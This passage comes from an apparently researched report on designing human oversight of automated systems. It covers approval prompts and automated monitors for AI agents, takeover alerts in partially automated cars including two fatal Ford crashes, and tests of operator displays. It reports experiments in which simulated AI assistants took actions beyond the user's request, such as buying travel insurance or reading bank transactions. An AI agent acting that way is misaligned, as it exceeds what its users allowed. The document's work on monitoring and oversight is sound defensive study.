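Researchers have studied the same problem in computer security warnings, such as a browser's message that a download may be unsafe. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, summarises earlier experiments. In one from 2013, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed. In another, 81% of participants ignored a download warning. In a third, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different.

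People habituate to warnings very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time they saw a warning. They also found that people habituated much less to "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

Vance and colleagues followed this up over longer periods. The first experiment combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the overall decline. In the second, a three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the apps' privacy permissions. By the end, people who saw standard warnings heeded them much less, while those whose warnings changed appearance still heeded them at a high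 rate. The changes were simple: a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. A summary from BYU Marriott School of Business, *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), gives the improvement as 20%.

*The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments on people who learn to dismiss everyday notifications. They also became habituated to security warnings that looked similar, including ones they had never seen. Making the warnings look different or require a different response reduced this effect. By the same logic, an agent that asks for approval 50 times for trivial steps trains its user to dismiss a dangerous request too.

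If every approval prompt were polymorphic (changing in appearance from one showing to the next), harmless requests would draw as much attention as dangerous ones. It seems better to reserve a distinct look for dangerous requests. The warning studies make this a reasonable bet, but they measured attention and whether people heeded privacy warnings, not whether developers can judge a command.

### Asking less often

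The simplest remedy is to cut the number of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because each request uses up attention. Suppose an automatic filter sends reviewers only the riskiest actions, including 80% of the dangerous ones. If reviewers refuse 13.6% of dangerous actions when they see everything, the filter is an improvement if they refuse more than 17% (13.6/80) of the dangerous actions it sends them.

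Yan's experiment suggests that they may not. In the experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as adding travel insurance or reading bank transactions. One group had to approve or reject every action. For the second group, an AI model let harmless actions through and left the rest for the participants to decide. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information.

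| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% |
| AI model filters the actions | 10 | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The filter removed eight harmless prompts, which raised the positive predictive value (PPV) of the remaining ones from 39% to 70%. At that PPV, the Berlin students answered nearly every alarm. But in Yan's study, people with the filter refused no more of the unrequested actions than people who saw every prompt. Some of the actions may have been welcome, since more than 80% of participants let the assistant phone the airport. The sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to build up.

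Rules did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which saved no attention because they still had to judge each action as it came up. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Another way to ask less often is to interrupt only for irreversible steps. This suits people's existing habits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Asking only about irreversible steps also lets an agent make mistakes that are easy to correct. But a program has to identify these steps, and reading a file can be one of them if the file contains a password that the agent then passes on. When Yan had an AI model sort tools by their consequences, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

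### Approving a whole plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people scrutinize plans more than individual actions. A plan comes before the work starts, describes a goal the user cares about, and requires one decision instead of dozens.

A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, however. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. People probably reject plans for similar reasons, so the 39% isn't evidence that they would spot a harmful step in a plan. An agent can also depart from its plan, and approval of the plan should not cover actions outside it.

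Checkpoints during the work can catch such departures. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to place them based on how long people need to check a step, find an error, correct it and redo the work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with them. The experiment measured efficiency, not whether people stopped harmful actions.

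### Showing what is at stake

A prompt could also show a severity level, with a plain box for a routine edit and a red one for deleting a database. The warning research supports this, as does the evidence that people respond differently to alarm levels that differ in reliability. But users may approve anything without a red box, including dangerous actions wrongly graded as routine. None of the agent experiments described here tested colours or severity levels.

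Hossain and colleagues tested the prompt's content instead. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send that auditor a file, and the request looked harmless unless the reviewer knew the file contained the raw invoices. In the last column of the table, refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit and refusing a safe one counts as a false alarm.

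| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 1.4 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 1.6 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 1.8 |

The rise in d′ suggests that people became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, rather than just refusing more often. Most of the gain came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each screen, and it disappeared for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Even the short description did far better than the prompts in Anthropic's study, probably in part because these volunteers had only 12 requests to judge and half were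 unsafe.

The better screens took at least twice as long to read as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours, so informative prompts are practical only if they are rare. A stated consequence can also be wrong, and if it is stated confidently, it could mislead the people it is meant to help. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it.

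### Blocking automatically, with a person as fallback

In Claude Code's auto mode, a program, rather than the user, first decides whether to allow an action. When it blocks one, it instructs the agent to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of an interruption, and repeated blocks are a sign that something may be wrong.

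Hossain and colleagues' system had a similar effect. When it blocked actions automatically, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 test runs instead of 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. When the monitor had incomplete records, blocking every uncertain case cut completed tasks to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

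The main objection to automated review is that users can't see what it allows. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial agents often make people choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they can do little to inspect or control. Users are also poorly placed to catch actions that the review wrongly allows, because they get no prompt about them. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

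These methods work best in combination. The table suggests defaults for a coding agent, alongside what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues they would permit.

| Action | Practitioners' answers | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| Read ordinary project files | 98% more willing if access is read-only | Allow and record |
| Edit files in an isolated copy | 82% more willing in a controlled environment | Allow, with an undo button |
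| Delete files | 69% less willing, 23% never | Ask, listing what would be lost and whether a backup exists |
| Read sensitive data | 62% never | Block unless the user has named the data |
| Use administrator rights | 56% never | Block, and let the user run the command |

Under these defaults, only deletion produces a routine prompt, so the user can reasonably spend half a minute on each one.

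## Getting the operator to take over in time

A takeover request is a signal for the operator to take control from the automation. The main difficulty is giving the operator enough time, since even a correct alert is useless if it comes too late. A system can pause at an approval prompt until someone answers, but a car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres for every second its driver takes to respond.

### A time budget

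The time available must be longer than the operator needs to notice the alert, understand it and act:

$$T_{\text{available}} > T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{act}}$$

The machine needs time to respond too, and that comes out of the same budget. Suppose a car is driving itself at 33.3 metres per second (120 km/h) when it alerts the driver to a stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead. At constant speed it would arrive in 6 seconds. But if the brakes slow it by 7 m/s², it needs 79 metres to stop. With $D$ for the distance, $v$ for the speed and $a$ for the deceleration, the driver has to start braking within:

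$$T_{\text{available}} = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a} = 6.0 - 2.4 = 3.6 \text{ seconds}$$

The times below are invented, for one driver who is watching the road and another who is reading a message on the car's screen.

| Step | Attentive driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Understand what is wrong | 0.7 s | 2.5 s |
| Move a foot to the brake and press it | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
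| Total | 1.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Compared with the 3.6 s available | 2.1 s to spare | 0.9 s too late |

The distracted driver starts braking 50 metres from the vehicle and hits it at about 73 km/h. To stop in time, the driver would need the alert about 230 metres, or 6.9 seconds, from the vehicle.

*Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) describes a study in which an alert 5 to 7 seconds ahead was enough for drivers to avoid a stationary object, even if they hadn't been watching the road. In another, drivers who had let the car take over and were about 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front failed to avoid a broken-down car 47.5% of the time.

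Alerting the operator earlier has drawbacks. Ford told the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated two fatal crashes of Ford cars, that sensors are more likely to pick out the wrong object at long range (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). Earlier alerts are therefore more often false, and operators may respond to them more slowly, which would use up some of the time gained.

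### How cars show which mode they are in

A driver who already knows what the car is doing needs less time to understand an alert. How much the driver knows depends partly on the level of automation. At Level 2, on the scale that US regulators use, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must be ready to take over when the car signals.

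Carmakers use different colours to show that Level 2 assistance is on. General Motors' Super Cruise has a light bar on the steering wheel that is green while the car steers. It flashes green if the driver should look at the road and red if the driver must take over. Tesla shows a blue steering-wheel symbol when Autopilot is steering and a grey one when it is available but off. Ford's BlueCruise also uses blue for hands-free driving.

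Green suggests that all is well, which is risky when the driver still has to watch for hazards. Blue doesn't suggest this, but it has no familiar meaning, so drivers have to learn it for each make of car. On Super Cruise's light bar, blue means the driver is steering and the system is standing by, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in a Ford. Super Cruise's light bar also flashes green when the driver isn't paying attention, although European aviation regulators rejected flashing green for abnormal conditions in cockpits.

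BlueCruise has a hands-free mode, for certain mapped motorways, and a hands-required mode, each with its own icon. The car can switch modes by itself, for example if the driver accelerates beyond 80 mph in hands-free mode. During one of the trips that ended in a crash, it twice switched from hands-free to hands-required and displayed a message to hold the wheel. Both times the driver did so within two seconds. Two cases prove little, but the message described a simple action that the driver could take immediately.

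Icons alone are easier to miss, even for professionals. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Small text labels on the main flight display showed the autopilot's mode. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at these labels, and often failed to notice when the autopilot changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. Drivers have less training and also have to watch the traffic, so a small icon is unlikely to be enough when a mode change requires action.

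The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2018). It treats displaying the current mode and transferring control as separate problems, and gives separate guidance for transfers to the car and back to the driver. It also covers drivers' understanding of the system, and messages that drivers see, hear or feel. Its general principle is that the display should fit drivers' limitations, capabilities and expectations.

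The guide is not binding, and its disclaimer says that its opinions are not necessarily NHTSA's. In 2026 the NTSB found that the United States still had no comprehensive federal guidelines on how carmakers should implement Level 2 systems. The transport department's four automated-vehicle policies cover only Levels 3 to 5.

### Two crashes in hands-free mode

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at night on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, or about 120 km/h, the speed in the earlier example. Eight days later, another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph and killed two people. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked before impact.

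Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. It did this because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. A separate emergency braking system can react to stationary vehicles, but Ford told investigators that it doesn't expect current systems of this type to do so at high speed at night.

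The driver was therefore the main protection against hitting a stopped car, but a hands-free icon does not make that clear. The owner's manual did not explain the 65 mph limit either. The car always measures its speed, so a display could show this limitation whenever it applies.

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A camera on the steering column recorded where he was looking. The distances in the table are calculated from the car's speed.

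| Seconds before impact | Driver looked at | Distance to the Honda |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 167 to 120 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 to 107 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 107 to 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 to 40 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 40 to 7 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 to 0 m |

With the braking assumed earlier, he had to brake at least 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. By that point in these five seconds, he had looked at the road for only 0.4 seconds. He might still have steered around the Honda a little later, as the driver ahead had done.

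The monitoring system nevertheless rated him as attentive throughout. It gave an alert only after a driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. None of his glances at the screen reached two seconds, the maximum recommended in NHTSA's guidelines on in-car devices. But he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, and received alerts to look at the road 29 and 8 seconds before it.

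Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. The car must alert the driver after he or she looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver exceeded the ten-second limit. Another alert might have prompted only another brief glance, but a two-second look would have given him a better chance of seeing the Honda.

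The Philadelphia driver received an alert 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the system recorded her as looking towards the windscreen. A camera image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position and found that the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol and driving 27 mph over the speed limit, so a better attention alert might not have prevented the crash.

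The NTSB found that both drivers relied too much on the automation and that Ford's monitoring did not effectively prevent distraction. It recommended that Ford add alerts for repeated short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. A Ford spokesperson told CNN that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because a system can work as designed and still count a 0.2-second glance as attention.

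### An acknowledgement does not show understanding

The Automatic Warning System on British trains has a similar flaw. The driver hears a bell or a similar tone when the signal ahead is clear and a horn when it isn't. The driver has to press a button within two or three seconds of the horn, or the train brakes automatically. But the horn sounds the same for red signals as for yellow ones, which tell the driver to prepare to slow down or stop. On a busy line the driver may pass many yellow signals in a row, and pressing the button can become a habit. A driver who presses it without thinking still cancels the automatic braking.

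After a driver cancels the horn, a black-and-yellow disc in the cab reminds them that they acknowledged a warning, but doesn't show whether the signal was yellow or red. British railways later added a second system that stops a train if it passes a red signal where the equipment is fitted. The driver can't prevent this by pressing a button beforehand.

Early car systems used an equally weak test. Tesla's Autopilot measured the turning force of drivers' hands on the wheel to judge whether they were engaged. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected this force for a total of only 25 seconds. In another crash in Mountain View, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

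Frequent reminders probably make these responses more automatic. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving in which people using a hands-on system received a first warning to hold the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. At 65 mph, that is about 20 warnings an hour, while the limit given in control-room guides for what an operator can manage is about 12.

A glance, a button press or a hand on the wheel shows that someone reacted, but not that they know what is wrong. A better test requires a response that depends on the content of the alert. For example, before deleting a database, an AI agent could ask the user to type the database's name rather than click "OK". This takes longer and shows only that the user read the name. In a car, the best available evidence that the driver has understood is usually the action they take, such as braking.

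### Sound, icons, light and vibration

van den Beukel and colleagues tested whether a fuller display helps drivers supervise a car and take over from it. In a simulator, 37 people aged 20 to 64 used an assistant that steered and kept its distance in slow motorway traffic. They could read news or choose music on a tablet when they thought it was safe. Each person tried three displays:

| Display | "Pay attention" | "Take over" |
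|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | One beep | Rattling sound |
| Sound and dashboard icons | The same beep, with an icon showing the system's state | The same rattle, with a different icon |
| Sound, light and vibration | The same beep, with yellow light on the side where attention was needed | The same rattle, with red light and two pulses in the seat |

The third display also had a blue light around the steering wheel while the automation was working normally. Some situations needed only the driver's attention, such as vehicles joining from a slip road. In others the driver had to act, such as when the car in front braked harder than the assistant could.

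With lights, drivers detected hazards better and knew more about what was happening in some situations that needed attention. But when drivers had to intervene, neither the icons nor the combination of light and vibration helped more than sound alone. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that so many signals at once annoyed drivers enough to cancel any benefit.

Another possible reason is that the signals did not tell drivers what to do, and nobody had explained them beforehand. In the Delft colour study, by contrast, the screen showed the word "Brake", and drivers reacted faster than with sound alone. The Dutch experiment also planned for only about 24 trials of each display in each situation, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, a display that helps people supervise won't necessarily help them take over.

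Stronger signals can also backfire. Van den Beukel and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which most people crashed without a warning, but most also crashed when a loud voice said "Danger", perhaps because it startled them. Other research they cite found that changing the colour of a light or the pulse of a vibration can make a signal seem more urgent without being much more annoying.

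### Failures the car does not announce

If the car fails to detect a hazard, it doesn't ask the driver to take over. Its status light also stays normal, as it does for any state the car's monitor can't detect. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drivers could spot such failures when shown what the car had detected and where it planned to go.

Forty-eight drivers each went through six failures in a simulator, such as the car missing a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car. One group saw coloured boxes around every object the car had detected, a second saw the car's planned path as a green line, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. When the car missed a hazard, it gave no alert, but the box was absent or the green line ran straight through the hazard.

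The driver never took over in 32 of the 218 events in the published counts, about 15%. When drivers did take over, they did so late, with an average of 1.1 seconds left. The study counted any firm steering or braking during the event as a success, without checking whether it would have prevented a crash.

These drivers had practised on a similar failure and then had six more in a single drive. Someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for months would probably do worse.

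The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.6 points higher, on a scale up to 7, than those with no display, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. In a statistical model that combined these steps, all three displays indirectly increased takeovers. But drivers gave their ratings after each event, so having just avoided a pedestrian may have made some feel more aware. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also have missed a direct effect.

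The green line raised trust by 16 points compared with no display, and the line and boxes together raised it by 21, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91. This is worrying because the car kept failing to detect hazards. Showing both also led to lower awareness than showing the boxes alone, perhaps because it cluttered the view. A missing box is hard to spot anyway, because the driver has to notice that something isn't there.

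Drivers took over less often and about 0.6 seconds later at night. The paper's discussion describes drivers as more aware at night, but its results show lower awareness ratings. A designer shouldn't count on darkness to make drivers more careful.

### More automation, slower recovery

How quickly people recover from a failure also depends on how much of the work the automation normally does. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. In a simulated air traffic control task, 204 students had to keep aircraft from flying too close together.

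For half of the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. They worked out which of these pairs would come too close and moved one of the aircraft. For the other half, the automation found these conflicts and resolved them itself. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six without any alert.

Students whose automation did everything took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed than students who judged aircraft pairs throughout the task. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of these conflicts they resolved. Judging pairs probably left students better prepared when the highlighting failed, but those students also intervened more often when there was no conflict.

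A 12-second delay may be acceptable for controllers who have minutes to prevent a conflict, but in the earlier car example it would be twice the time to impact. A designer who automates more of a task should therefore allow more time for takeover or rely less on the operator to intervene.

The odds of resolving a missed conflict also fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that a student's workload rating rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. Response times measured with rested, unhurried people will therefore probably make the time budget look more generous than it is.

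### Designing the takeover

The time budget should come first, because it determines whether there is any point in asking the operator. If a distracted operator needs 4.5 seconds and the system can give only two, the system has to act by itself. If there is enough time, the design can follow four steps:

1. Name the action in the message. "Brake" is better than "System limit reached", because the operator doesn't have to work out what to do. If the right action isn't known, the message should name what to check, such as "Look at the road".
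2. Combine senses. Use sound or vibration to reach an operator who is looking elsewhere, and a few words or a symbol to explain the problem. Each signal should have a purpose, since more signals are not always better.
3. Escalate if the operator doesn't respond. Start with a noticeable but not startling signal, and make it more urgent while there is still time to act. Only a response that deals with the problem should stop the escalation.
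4. Define what the system does if nobody responds, and start early enough for that action to work.

Ford's system follows much of this sequence. If the driver keeps looking away, it shows a message and sounds a chime, then switches to continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane markings. The San Antonio driver never reached that stage because his short glances kept resetting the count.

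Stopping isn't always safe either, because a car stopped in a motorway lane becomes the kind of obstacle that both Fords hit. Pulling onto the hard shoulder may be the safest fallback, but this requires automation that can change lanes without the driver. The car should also make clear that it has taken over, since most drivers in the Delft colour study wrongly thought they had handled the situation themselves.

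The same steps work for slower systems. Suppose an AI agent has prepared 400 supplier payments for a bank to send at 17:00, after which nobody can recall them. At 16:40, a separate check finds that 30 of the account numbers have changed since last month. The operator needs ten minutes to verify them, and the system needs one minute to hold the payments.

| Time | What happens if nobody has started checking |
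|---|---|
| 16:40 | The screen shows "Check 30 changed account numbers before 17:00", with a tone |
| 16:44 | The system phones the operator |
| 16:47 | The system phones a deputy |
| 16:49 | The system holds the 30 payments, tells both people and lets the other 370 go ahead |

Clicking "OK" on the message silences the tone, but to stop the sequence someone has to open the list and start marking account numbers as right or wrong. Any payments still unchecked at 16:59 stay on hold, so a person who starts and then gets called away can't let them through by accident. At worst, the fallback means 30 suppliers get their money late.

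## Testing whether operators act on the display

A display can follow every guideline and still fail with its operators, because most of the evidence behind the guidelines comes from students doing short tasks. Before accepting a display, a buyer should watch real operators use it and count the actions they take in response.

### What to measure

Suppose a company is choosing between two displays for the person who supervises its 40 claims-handling agents. It tests each display over 40 periods in which an agent is degraded and 200 normal ones, with these invented results:

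| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded states acted on | 30 of 40 (75%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Correct action within five minutes | 28 of 40 (70%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Unnecessary interventions | 12 of 200 (6%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| d′ of person and monitor together | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The 40 degraded states include any that the monitor missed. If the company counted only those that triggered an alert, a monitor that rarely gave one could score 100%. The time limit also applies to all 40, because an average response time leaves out the operators who never responded. A correct action means pausing the faulty agent, and clicking "acknowledge" doesn't count.

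Display B scored better on the first measure, but its users also intervened far more often when nothing was wrong. Judging by d′, they were no better at telling degraded agents from normal ones. If only 1% of periods in real use are degraded, they would catch one more fault per 1,000 periods and make 89 more unnecessary interventions. Display B is the better choice only if a missed fault does more than 89 times as much harm as an unnecessary intervention.

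The company should also calculate d′ for the monitor alone. If it is higher than d′ for the operators and monitor together, the operators are adding more errors than they remove. The company should test both displays with the same share of degraded periods, because d′ may change with how common faults are. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) cite studies in which another measure, d<sub>a</sub>, was more valid when the frequency of targets varied.

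### Why opinions are not enough

A trust questionnaire is much cheaper than a test like this, but it measures trust rather than whether operators act on the display. People can trust a display and still overlook its red light. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns that a user may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints afterwards. It therefore treats interviews as a supplement to observation. Asking operators which display they prefer can't replace testing either, as the example of the radiologists who liked the fuller AI display shows.

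Counting how often people follow an AI's advice isn't enough either, because an operator who always follows the display scores highly even when it is wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have used this count to measure both trust and appropriate reliance, which are different. To judge whether an operator relied on the display appropriately, the tester has to know the system's true state, which is easy if the tester created the fault.

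Interviews are still useful for finding out why an operator made a mistake. They should come after the session, so that the questions don't reveal what the test is about.

### A test session, step by step

Participants should be people who will do the job, with the same training they will get in practice. FDA guidance advises a gap between training and testing because people forget. An hour is enough in some cases, and a day or more is appropriate in others. The supplier's staff shouldn't take part because they know the display too well.

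During the session, operators need their usual other work and the usual number of alerts, including false ones. For the claims dashboard, that means about six alerts an hour, of which two are real. A four-hour session could look like this:

| Time | Event | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Ordinary work and alerts | Handles each alert as trained |
| 2:10 | An agent starts paying claims above its limit, and its light turns red | Pauses the agent within five minutes |
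| 2:50 | The monitor's data feed stops | Reports the failure and checks the agents by hand |
| 3:30 | Another agent overpays claims, but the monitor keeps sending normal readings | Notices the overpaid claims and pauses the agent |

A long quiet period in the test matters because people miss more problems when problems are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. The effect may be smaller for a status display, because a red light is easier to spot than a knife in a suitcase. But a test with a fault every five minutes will probably still make the display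 look better than it is.

A four-hour test can't reproduce the true rate of a serious fault that occurs once a year. The best available substitute is one unannounced fault after a long stretch of normal work. The company can tell operators that it is observing them, but not what it is looking for. Each operator can be surprised only once, because they will watch more closely after the first serious fault. The company should therefore vary which fault comes first from one operator to the next, and report responses to the first fault separately.

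Stopping the data feed tests whether the display changes from green and whether the operator notices. The fault at 3:30 is harder to notice because the display stays normal and operators can find the problem only in the claims themselves. Many will probably miss it. If they do, the company can't rely on them to catch a faulty monitor and needs to check the monitor more often. Aircraft manufacturers have to consider both kinds of failure. The FAA asks them to assess what happens if an alert is lost or malfunctions, including when the crew needs it.

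At least one participant should have a red-green colour-vision deficiency. Even a group of 15 men has a 29% chance of including nobody with the deficiency, so it is safer to recruit someone who has it. If that isn't possible, simulation software can show which colours look alike, but not how well someone who has lived with the deficiency would cope. The lighting should also vary, and FAA guidance on compliance tests gives darkness and shafts of sunlight as examples.

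### What regulators ask for

The FAA expects pilots with varied backgrounds and expertise to evaluate a cockpit alerting system. They should see the alerts singly and in combination, in all relevant phases of flight. The evaluation covers workload, possible errors and confusion, and how the system behaves when parts fail. A simulator is enough for some of this, but certain elements may need testing in the aircraft.

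For nuclear plants, the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) covers how an applicant chose the operating conditions for its tests, how it validated the complete control room and what its performance criteria were based on. The last of its twelve elements is monitoring human performance, so evaluation continues after the control room opens. *Human Factors Integrated System Validation*, which describes the services that the Norwegian research institute IFE offers to plants, lists plant control, workload, situation awareness and teamwork as measures.

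The FDA's 2016 guidance, the most specific about numbers, asks for at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. It also says that rare tasks need careful consideration if errors on them could cause serious harm. Observers record both errors and "close calls", in which the user recovers in time. A manufacturer can't propose better training as the fix for a serious error unless it has new data showing that the training works.

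The FDA replaced this text in August 2026 with a revised *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. The changes mainly affect definitions and documentation. The consultancy Emergo by UL writes in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency's expectations for this kind of testing have not fundamentally changed.

The FDA's minimum of 15 participants comes partly from Faulkner's 2003 study of 60 software users, in which random groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average. The FDA's test is meant to find problems and their causes, not to measure how often they occur, and it has no numerical pass mark. A test with 15 people will probably expose a confusing label, but it can't show that operators miss fewer than 5% of red lights.

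### How many trials are enough?

If operators respond correctly in all of $n$ independent trials, the highest true miss rate $p$ that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

| Trials without a miss | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if operators catch the fault in all 30 trials, their true miss rate could be nearly one in ten. With one miss in 30, it could be as high as about 15%.

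Comparing two displays takes more trials. For true response rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent responses needed for each display is roughly:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 is for a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The company needs about 160 responses per display to tell a response rate of 55% from one of 70%. Detecting a much larger improvement, from 55% to 85%, would take about 33 per display.

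It's tempting to get the 160 responses by testing 16 people ten times each, but responses from one person tend to be alike. In the first of the Berlin experiments on unreliable alarms, for example, some students ignored nearly every alarm and a few answered nearly all of them. Ten more responses from someone who ignores everything add little information about other operators. With $m$ responses per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective number is:

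$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, the 160 responses provide about as much information as 43 independent ones. That is enough to detect an improvement from 55% to about 82%, but detecting an improvement to 70% would require about 60 people with ten responses each. The same problem affects studies with professional crews, who are hard to recruit. The NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000) describes the experiment on alarm reduction, in which six crews completed 16 trials each. At the same correlation, those 96 trials would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones for estimating how crews in general respond.

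A test needs fewer people if each operator uses both displays in random order, because this removes much of the difference between people from the comparison. This doesn't work for the unannounced fault, because the second one is no longer a surprise. If the display is only for a team of ten, testing all ten repeatedly can also be enough, but the result applies only to that team and may change when people leave.

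### Planted tests in daily use

Operators may respond well on the day of the test and worse six months later. Airports deal with this through threat image projection, which occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat and learns at once whether it was planted. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold. In its study of approval prompts, Anthropic similarly planted one dangerous command per session.

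Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that such scores reflect how well screeners find real forbidden items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, they analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also found more real items. For each standard deviation increase in the planted-image score, a screener's odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher.

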